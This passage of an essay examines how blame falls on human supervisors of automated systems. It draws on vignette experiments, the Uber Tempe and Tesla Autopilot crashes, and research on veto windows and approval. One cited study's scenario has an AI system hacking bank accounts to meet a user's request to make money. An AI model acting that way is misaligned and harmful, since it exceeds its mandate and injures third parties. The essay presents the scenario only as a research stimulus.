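This is partly defensible. Tracing justifies blaming a driver who chose to use the entertainment system, as it did with Owen and his phone, but not one whose mind wandered, because nobody chooses that. Participants gave similar reasons in both cases, so the Delft researchers were unsure how much weight they gave to this difference. Most of the reasons concerned what Robyn had agreed to. Participants wrote that the driver had accepted the duty to supervise the car by using it, and that the manual made this duty clear. Marta's employer would make the same argument about her contract.

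The researchers did not tell participants that people are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods. The few who mentioned human limits unprompted held the driver less responsible. People might therefore judge supervisors more leniently if they knew more about supervision, but the study did not test this. Only a small minority of participants regularly drove a partially automated car.

Ability did matter in another experiment, by Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024). Participants sorted pictures of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an AI app, then read a story in which the app's mistake led to a poisoning. How much they blamed each party depended on whether they thought it was obliged and able to prevent the poisoning. Perhaps people excuse someone who cannot recognise a poisonous mushroom because few of us are expected to, whereas every driver is expected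 to watch the road. If so, observers will seldom excuse a supervisor for failing to notice something, because supervisors are expected to keep watch.

### What a manual mode does to blame

The humans in the MIT and Delft stories could always take control in principle. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) varied whether that option existed. Of the experiments on blame, theirs bear most directly on vetoes because they tested how an available but unused override affects the blame a person receives.

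The researchers first asked whether people want an override. Dinerstein (2024), describing the experiments in *The Illusion of Control*, reports that 97 Americans considered two fully self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Participants knew that self-driving cars had better safety records than human drivers, arrived sooner and suffered less wear. Most still wanted the manual mode.

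In the next experiment, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than a human driver, but it accidentally swerves into traffic and hits another car, and both drivers are badly hurt. Half read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode, but that the owner had chosen autonomous mode. All participants used seven-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, their anger at the owner, and the liability of the owner and the manufacturer.

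When the car had a manual mode, participants condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. People who owned cars with some self-driving features responded the same way.

Arnestad and colleagues found the same pattern outside driving. In one story, a robot surgeon mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour, and the patient dies. In another, an AI system mistakes an early cancer on an X-ray for healthy tissue. In a third, a financial planner lets a program manage a widow's account, and it invests all her money in a company that goes bankrupt hours later. According to Dinerstein, participants always held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human operator, but less so when the human could have overridden the machine.

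To find out why, researchers ran a further experiment in which they gave 454 Americans a story about an autonomous car that injures a child. They varied whether the car had a manual mode and whether its AI was as likely as a human to make a mistake or less likely. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine the human preventing it. Both judgments were associated with more blame. The pattern held even when the AI was the safer driver.

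An owner's responsibility for choosing the autonomous mode doesn't justify the extra blame if the car drives better than the owner. In that case the choice was right, because driving by hand would have put more people at risk, and participants blamed the owner more only because it happened to turn out badly. Arnestad and colleagues add that people assign this extra responsibility even when the human lacks the time or ability to take control, as in Marta's case.

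They tested a standing option that the owner had declined before the trip. In a veto window, the system instead announces a particular action and gives the supervisor a deadline. The announcement might increase blame because observers can easily imagine the supervisor pressing the button at that moment, or it might reduce blame if they learn that the supervisor had only ten seconds. An experiment to find out would have to vary the deadline as well as whether the supervisor has a button.

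The results also suggest how a moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it. Customers want a manual mode, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to provide one. Once it exists, observers hold the manufacturer less liable, whatever its motive for providing it.

### Approving compared with watching

A supervisor in the loop has more control than one on the loop, but observers seem to ignore this difference. In the experiments in *In the loop, out of sync*, a hospital AI wrongly classes an incoming patient as low priority, and the patient dies. The first experiment had 260 participants. Some read that a nurse had to authorise the AI's decisions (in the loop), some that the nurse intervened only when necessary (on the loop), and some that the AI worked without human control (out of the loop).

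Participants held the nurse far less responsible when the nurse was out of the loop, a very large difference by the usual standards of psychology. But they rated the nurse nearly as responsible on the loop as in the loop. With fewer than 90 people reading each version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. If the finding holds, a hospital that replaces the nurse's required approval with a veto window, in which the AI acts unless the nurse objects, weakens the nurse's control but does little to reduce the blame the nurse can expect.

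In a second experiment, with 520 people, the AI either met or violated Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. When the conditions were violated, participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but they did not blame the nurse any less. This fits Kiener's view that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's, but the nurse might reasonably complain that nobody considered whether the AI's bad design had made the mistake harder to catch.

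### Human and AI on the same team

In the experiments so far, participants were usually told who had done what. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants that a two-member team at a bank had processed loan applications and that an internal investigation had found the team at fault. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system, but nothing in the story pointed to one member over the other. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members.

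In one of the four studies, 602 participants judged an employee they had never met. The team in one version had falsified customers' financial information, and customers received loans they could not afford. Participants assigned the employee about 65 points out of 100 when the employee's partner was an AI, compared with 51 when the partner was human. In another version, the team had merely put the wrong numbers on files, and the figures were similar, at 65 and 54. In a later study about discriminatory lending, the employee again received more points when paired with an AI, a difference of about 9. The effect also appeared when participants imagined themselves in the employee's job.

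Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague would, and the researchers attribute a little under half of the shift in responsibility to this perception. Whether participants thought the AI had a mind did not explain the shift.

Nyilasy and colleagues say that participants should have split the blame evenly, since nobody knew which team member had made the mistake. That is debatable, because someone who thinks a machine cannot be morally responsible for anything has a good reason to move the slider towards the human, even without thinking that the human did anything wrong. The slider also offered no way to blame the company that sold the AI or the managers who introduced it, so participants who wanted to hold a person responsible could only choose the employee. The study was limited to stories about bank loans, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance,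 so readers cannot check that they settled on their analysis before seeing the data.

### When observers blame the machine as much, or more

Other experiments have found no special leniency towards machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine both contribute to a harm. Participants gave more blame to whichever had broken a norm, and this effect was the same size for humans and machines. The third study also found a partial trade-off, in which the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

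Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, compared blame for accidents involving self-driving cars and human drivers. When given no details of the accident, their 2,647 participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver. They also assigned high blame to others connected with the accident, such as the car company, but only when the car drove itself.

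Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that whether participants blamed the human or the AI more depended on who chose the harmful act. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. In one experiment, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, a new group rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

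The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. Participants gave the human about 94 points of blame, compared with about 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. But they still blamed an AI that chose a harmful method more than they blamed the human who had asked for something harmless.

Carro and Lagnado also varied how many parties the story mentioned. They added the company that had developed the AI and had either ignored the results of its safety tests or not carried them out. Participants held the developer highly responsible and blamed the user less, while their view of the AI hardly changed. Splitting the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out also reduced blame for the user who had asked only for money, from about 50 points to 28, although the user had done exactly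 the same thing.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) also gives reason to be cautious about any simple ranking of who gets blamed. In its three studies of harm caused by algorithms, participants blamed both developers and users heavily. How much they blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought an AI system could deserve blame.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Stojilović and colleagues compared a self-driving car with a human driver, while the MIT team compared a human and a machine that shared one car and had both failed. Someone can, without contradiction, blame a self-driving car heavily when it drives alone and somewhat less when a human was supposed to be watching. The MIT participants blamed the machine most when it had no human partner.

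When only one party makes a mistake, people blame that party, as the MIT team found for bad interventions. The human's disadvantage appears mainly when both have failed or when nobody knows who did. But Meier and colleagues found no disadvantage in cases where human and machine both contributed. The most likely explanation is that their human and machine acted independently, and neither had the job of correcting the other. A stand-by driver who does nothing has broken an additional norm, the duty to supervise. So giving a person that duty will attract blame to them even if observers blame humans and machines equally for breaking norms.

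The override experiments fit this explanation, though not perfectly. A human with no means of taking control cannot easily break a duty to do so, and the nurse who was out of the loop received much less blame. But the owner in the experiments on manual mode had not agreed to supervise anything. Simply having the option to take control seems to make observers think the person should have used it.

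The type of task seems to matter less than these differences, although the evidence is thin. Arnestad and colleagues found the same effect in driving, surgery, radiology and finance, and Meier and colleagues found equal treatment across driving, medicine and the military. But Carro and Lagnado list earlier studies that conflict even within similar settings. Some found that people blamed automated vehicles more than humans, one found little difference in healthcare, and one found that people blamed a robot in agriculture less than a person who made the same decision.

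People's beliefs about machines probably explain some of the remaining variation. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that after an error, people who expected automation to work perfectly blamed a human analyst less and the AI more. The study had 48 participants, so this result is only suggestive. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who saw human-like mental qualities in an AI blamed it more.

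In Joo's research, the effect on everyone else's blame depended on how she asked. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who had to divide up the blame gave less of it to the company when they saw the AI as human-like. Participants who rated each party separately did not blame the company any less. A slider like the one in the bank experiments forces people to take responsibility from one party to give it to another, so they can appear to excuse the machine at the human's expense when they merely think the human more responsible. In other experiments, on autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers, however, researchers got the same results with both methods.

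### From invented stories to real accidents

Almost all of this evidence comes from online participants who read a few paragraphs about fictional people. Most participants were American, British or Norwegian, and they were paid little (the MIT team paid its Mechanical Turk workers between 30 and 60 US cents). They risked nothing by answering and did not have to defend their answers to anyone. Mock-juror studies, in which people decide an invented lawsuit, come somewhat closer to a real verdict.

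The MIT researchers partly defend their use of invented cases. They point out that when people respond differently to invented and real situations, the difference is mostly in what they themselves would do, and less often in how they judge others. Judging a stranger in a story is not very different from judging one in the news. They also note that press coverage of the Tesla and Uber crashes concentrated on inattentive drivers, as their findings would predict. This gives some reassurance about the direction of the effect but not about its size, which fell from 17 points to less than 3 within their own research.

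A harder problem is that vignettes tell participants the facts, such as that both drivers failed or that the hospital's software was badly designed. After Three Mile Island, newspaper readers first learned that operators had made mistakes, and many probably never learned about the misleading valve light. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user less when the story included a developer who had neglected safety tests. People who never hear about the developer cannot adjust their judgment in this way, and after a real accident it may take investigators months to find out what the developer did.

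## Who was held responsible after real failures?

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators published their full findings twenty months later, after a prosecutor had cleared the company. Readers can use those findings to compare what the supervisor could have done with what the company had done, and both with the punishment that followed.

### The crash in Tempe

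The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent others. It does not assign blame, and Congress has barred people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash second by second from the car's data and video.

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system it was still developing. The car drove itself around a fixed route of about 11 miles while one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. She was a human on the loop, required by company rules to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 pm, the car was travelling at about 45 mph when Herzberg began walking a bicycle across the road at a place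 with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object and treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classes her as a bicycle, and then predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
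| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system holds back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had also designed it to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road.

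The one-second delay was also deliberate. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when a hazard called for hard braking, the system held off while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not tell the operator that it was waiting. After the delay, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. If it could not do so within the braking limit the engineers had set, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

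A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it.

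Her lawyers later said she had instead been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone resting on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). If this is true, her employer's messages helped distract her, which would partly excuse her, though she would still have been looking away from the road.

### What an attentive operator could have done

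The NTSB estimated how much time Vasquez would have had to react if she had been watching. She would have had 3.5 seconds from the moment the system first detected Herzberg, but the car was still in a bend then, and even an attentive driver might not have seen her. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, as Herzberg was entering the lane next to it. A driver who noticed her then would have had 1.9 seconds to react, because the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

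Dashboard video made the road look so dark that Herzberg seemed to appear only two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it much brighter than it looked in the video. In a test four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so the test probably overstates how far away an operator would have seen her.

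The estimate of two to four seconds also assumes that Vasquez would brake on seeing a pedestrian, as an ordinary driver would. A supervisor first has to judge whether the car will brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and for part of the available time Herzberg was still in the next lane, so an attentive operator might have lost a second waiting for the car to respond. But taking over was easy, because touching the brake switched the system off at once, and Uber had trained its operators to anticipate people crossing in the middle of the road. The NTSB's conclusion seems right, though the margin was probably smaller than its figures suggest.

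### What Uber had done

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and if the systems sent conflicting commands, the brakes had no way to prioritize one over the other.

Volvo, which had an interest in showing that its own equipment worked, simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a real car of the same model on a track with a moving dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

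Uber had solved the technical problem by the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash. It had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority, so the factory braking could stay on.

Until the autumn of 2017, two Uber employees rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, saying that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change made the remaining operator's job harder and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road. Vasquez had trained with a second person in the car and began working towards the single-operator role in October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

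Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. So the company knew that operators used their phones while supervising the car. Vasquez had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at her recordings before the crash. They did not establish whether she had behaved the same way on earlier shifts, so it is unknown whether a check would have caught her.

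Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. After the crash it created a safety department, put a second person back in each car, and installed a system that chimes and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He criticised Vasquez for using her phone and Uber for not checking whether operators obeyed the ban on phones.

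### Who was punished for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no civil court decided how much the company was at fault. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. Uber laid off Vasquez when it closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash.

The prosecutor for Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a conflict of interest because of a previous working relationship with Uber, and passed the decision on charges to another county. In March 2019 that county's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, returned the case with a short letter. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". With Uber out of the case, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict and could decide whether to charge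 the driver.

A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020). Safety advocates quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) objected that prosecutors were pursuing her and not her employer.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reported the arguments in court. Her lawyer said that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash had been only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

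Polk's letter does not explain why Uber faced no charge, but one likely reason is that Uber had few rules to break. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars with a person inside, and the federal government had no safety standards for such systems. Vasquez, however, had broken a clear company ban on phones, and Arizona law forbids people to watch video while driving. A prosecutor looking for a breach of duty would find minutes of video showing the operator's breach, while the company's lay in choices that no regulator had prohibited. This resembles the certification of autopilots, where the pilot can be the only part of the system that officially fails.

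The order in which investigators listed the causes may also have affected who was blamed. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safeguards against inattention as contributing factors. Newsday called her failure the main cause. The NTSB was describing what caused the crash, but a reader could easily take Newsday's summary as a ranking of blame.

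### Does Tempe fit the concept?

Vasquez has much less of an excuse than Marta on the five questions. She could see the road, she had been trained for this kind of hazard, and she could take over without asking anyone. She had a little time, and braking would probably have worked. Marta was only nominally a supervisor, but Vasquez was closer to Owen when he missed the notice because he was looking at his phone, and tracing gives a fair reason to blame her.

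Vasquez's best defence is that her lapse was predictable. The NTSB reviewed research on people who monitor automated systems and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". The research also suggests that people monitor a reliable system less well than an unreliable one. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. If Uber's emergency plan depended on every operator staying alert on every lap, it was going to fail with one of them.

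This argument supports blaming Uber more than it excuses Vasquez, who put a phone within view before setting off. The NTSB called her 26-second glance deliberate, although it also described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be true, since confidence in the car may have made the phone seem harmless, but she had been told not to use it.

The Tempe crash is a poor example of a moral crumple zone if the concept requires an operator who could not have prevented the harm, but it is a better example of how blame concentrates on the person closest to the harm. Vasquez deserved some blame, but she was the only person convicted for a death that several careless decisions at Uber had made more likely.

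### The Tesla cases

Drivers who use Tesla's Autopilot also supervise an automated system, but they are customers, not trained employees. Autopilot can steer and respond to slowing traffic, but the driver must watch constantly. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, on Autopilot, hit a lorry's trailer. The NTSB included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause, and reached the same finding about a crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Florida crash, the NTSB urged six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting when a driver has stopped paying attention. The risk of driver inattention was therefore documented before either of the cases that follow.

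In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. As in Tempe, prosecutors charged the person at the wheel. The charge, brought in 2022, was vehicular manslaughter, and Newsday described the case as apparently the first felony prosecution of a motorist using a partially automated driving system. It may have been easier to justify than the Tempe charge, since a driver who is watching the road normally has longer to notice a red light than Vasquez had to notice Herzberg.

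In April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a civil jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

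Tesla still has to pay $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reported that the judge had defined gross negligence for the jurors as a conscious disregard for people's lives, safety or rights. She told them to set punitive damages high enough to punish the company but not so high as to destroy it financially. The $200 million was about 0.02% of Tesla's value, which was about a trillion dollars.

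The jury's percentages therefore only partly show how it judged Tesla. It assigned the company the smaller share of the fault, but more than four fifths of the money Tesla owes is punitive damages for its own conduct. A criminal court cannot divide fault this way, because it can only decide whether the defendant is guilty. Vasquez's judge could not have assigned a third of the fault for Herzberg's death to Uber.

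The MIT team feared that juries would excuse manufacturers when human and machine both fail. This jury did not excuse Tesla, even though McGee had plainly stopped watching the road. A Marquette University Law School commentator thought Tesla should take the result as a warning that its strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. One verdict cannot refute the MIT team's prediction, but it fits what Carro and Lagnado found when they told participants about a careless developer.

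How much blame McGee deserves depends on what he had reason to believe. Benavides's estate and Angulo argue that he was misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, September 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, McGee knew less about the danger than Vasquez, whose employer had taught her the limits of its system. He would still deserve some blame, because bending down to search the floor of a car at 62 mph is dangerous almost regardless of what the car can do. The plaintiffs have a financial reason to stress Tesla's role, since few drivers could pay damages this large.

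In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups asked for a reversal in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. In November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). If Tesla wins on that ground, legal responsibility will move back towards the driver.

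### When the software is the scapegoat

Blame can also move to the machine. Herzberg's death can accurately be described as the failure of a computer that tracked her for more than five seconds and never identified her as a person, but this leaves out everyone who made the computer behave that way.

The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to plan for its automated driving system's errors. It said that developers should expect errors from any such system, because identifying objects is hard for all of them. Uber knew that people cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them, but its software made no allowance for this. People at Uber also chose to discard the tracking history, delay the brakes and run the car without Volvo's emergency braking.

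A company could gain from blaming its software much as it gains from blaming the operator, because either way no manager has to explain a decision. The public may also find it more satisfying to blame a faulty computer than a decision about staffing. Joo's experiments suggest that blaming the software might work on some people who see the AI as human-like.

Operators also have an incentive to blame the machine, but Vasquez's lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car alone. The Benavides plaintiffs likewise argued about what Tesla had built and what it had led a driver to believe. Such arguments concern a specific decision that somebody could have made differently, so they can be tested against company records, unlike the claim that "the AI did it."

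### What a few famous cases can show

These cases show that the person at the wheel can be the only one convicted and that a jury can also make the manufacturer pay, but not how often either happens. All of them involved deaths in the United States, and journalists covered them partly because they were the first of their kind. A supervisor blamed for a damaged shipment or a wrongly refused loan is unlikely to appear in a national newspaper.

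Settlements hide more cases. The Miami jury assigned Tesla a percentage of the blame, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family and avoided a trial at which jurors might have done the same. A count of verdicts would therefore miss companies that settled, whether to accept some responsibility or to keep their conduct out of court. Prosecutors' decisions not to charge anyone also seldom attract attention.

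According to Uber's internal records, its test cars were in autonomous mode during 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. That operator did what the job required and still caused a collision, so the incident is a better test of how a company treats its supervisors than a case in which the operator was watching a phone. The NTSB did not report whether Uber blamed that operator. To estimate how common moral crumple zones are, researchers would need records like these from many companies, along with what happened afterwards to the person in charge.

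The Tempe and Key Largo cases differ in ways that limit the comparison. Vasquez was an employee facing a criminal charge in Arizona, while McGee was a customer whose driving came before a civil jury in Florida. Any of these differences might explain why Tesla was found at fault and Uber was not. Both drivers were looking away, so neither case shows how the public or the courts would treat a supervisor who was paying attention and had no real chance to act. The operators at Three Mile Island are a closer example of that.

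## How does a veto window turn silence into approval?

Rafaela Vasquez could take over at any point on her route, but she had no warning of which moment would matter. A supervisor with a veto window seems to be in a better position, because she knows which action to check and how long she has to stop it. But the action goes ahead if she does nothing, and other people may later treat her silence as a decision.

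### Between asking and telling

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. The scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person, and the veto window is level 6.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the person does not respond |
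|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action has already happened |

Researchers often call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception", as Cummings and Mitchell do in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The default at level 5 is hold-unless-approved, so a proposed action does not go ahead if nobody responds. At level 6 it is execute-unless-vetoed, so silence lets an announced action go ahead. Owen, the supervisor who gets thirty minutes' notice of each power cut, could have the same list of addresses and the same half hour under either default. But if someone called him away before he responded, the power would stay on at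 level 5 and be cut at level 6.

The scale ranks arrangements by how much the computer does, and a higher level doesn't always leave the person with less control. Owen's veto gives him more control than Marta would have if she had to approve each cut within ten seconds, knowing only a circuit number. As the veto window shrinks, level 6 becomes more like level 7, because a supervisor with half a second to object is in effect only being informed. How many mistakes a supervisor catches depends on the length of the window and on how many other windows are open at the same time.

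### From announcement to execution

Suppose Owen's software announces at 18:00 that it will cut circuit 22 at 18:30. To stop a wrong cut, Owen has to notice the announcement, understand it, decide to object and act before the deadline. He can fail at any of these steps.

People watching a reliable system find it hard to notice problems. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reviewed research on airline pilots and found that in highly automated cockpits they move away from scanning all their instruments and check the ones they expect to change. They then miss changes they did not expect. In some airliners, choosing a different runway makes the flight computer delete altitude limits the pilots entered earlier, and they often don't notice. In December 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 flying to Cali, Colombia, entered the wrong navigation point, and the aircraft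 began to turn back almost the way it had come. The crew took nearly a minute to notice, and the aircraft crashed in the mountains.

A supervisor who sees the announcement may still not understand it. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Owen could likewise miss the address of a man on a ventilator, even if it was on his list.

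Suppose Owen does spot the address, but the flat number does not match the register. If he cancels, the software will cut another circuit and other households will lose power. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers. They used a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, while one who waits for better evidence has little time left to solve the problem. Owen's deadline limits how long he can wait but does not help him decide.

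Finally, the objection has to work. On 26 April 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing. The automation commanded a climb while the pilots tried to descend, and the design did not let them override the autopilot by pushing on the controls. They did not work out that they had to disconnect it, and 264 people died.

At 18:30 the software cuts the power and logs "circuit 22, announced 18:00, not vetoed, executed 18:30". This entry would be accurate whether Owen checked every address and agreed with the cut, was still puzzling over the flat number when the time ran out, pressed the button a second late, or spent the half hour dealing with a fallen power line and never saw the notice. Someone who reads the log after a death cannot tell which of these happened, and may well assume that Owen reviewed the cut and let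 it go ahead.

Under a hold-unless-approved rule, the log would show Owen's approval if he had agreed. Otherwise the circuit would have stayed on, and the log would show that nobody had approved the cut in time. Under execute-unless-vetoed, the cut goes ahead and the log entry is the same whether he agreed, had doubts, responded too late or was absent. The company may still have a good reason to prefer this rule, because waiting for approval could let the whole network overload if nobody answers.

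Silence can be a form of agreement. The philosopher A. John Simmons, writing in 1976 about whether citizens tacitly consent to their governments, describes a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting has moved and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the members have thereby agreed. Simmons thinks such silence counts as agreement only if the members know that the chairman is asking for their consent, have a reasonable time to object, and know when that time ends. Objecting must also be easy and must not harm them too much.

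Owen meets these conditions on a quiet evening, if his employer does not make him justify every cancellation. Marta does not, because ten seconds is not a reasonable time to check a circuit she knows nothing about. The log records only that no veto arrived, not whether the supervisor met the conditions for silence to count as consent.

### Approval and veto in experiments

If silence is poor evidence of agreement, we might expect supervisors who must approve each action to perform better than those who can only veto. The few experiments that compare the two partly support this. Ruff and colleagues had operators control up to four simulated drones by hand, by approving the automation's proposals, or by vetoing them. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, report that approval had clear performance advantages over both other methods. But Cummings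 and Mitchell, who looked at two studies by Ruff's group, describe the results for vetoes as mixed. Approval produced the best performance and situation awareness in the first study, but there was no difference in the second.

Cummings and Mitchell also criticise these studies for not distinguishing between the automation of flying, navigating and managing the mission, which makes it hard to tell where approval helped. In their own experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, and the researchers varied only the level of support for managing the mission. At the three lower levels, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves, using a table, a timeline, or a timeline plus recommendations. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired them, showing a box up to 30 seconds before each step so that the participant could veto it.

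Participants with the veto boxes performed best on several measures, but they also showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's proposals without checking them. Both findings are plausible, because a computer that fires on schedule will miss fewer deadlines than a busy person but will also fire when it should not. The experiment had 12 participants and no group that approved the computer's actions, so it cannot show whether requiring approval would have been better.

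Approval can also fail when a system has no veto window and needs consent before it acts. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out incorrectly. The automation needed the pilots' consent, but they often failed to notice these conflicts and let it proceed, especially under time pressure. They were worst at catching errors in how the automation carried out an instruction, and most likely to miss these when it did more than they expected. Announcing one action does not alert a supervisor to other actions the system will also take.

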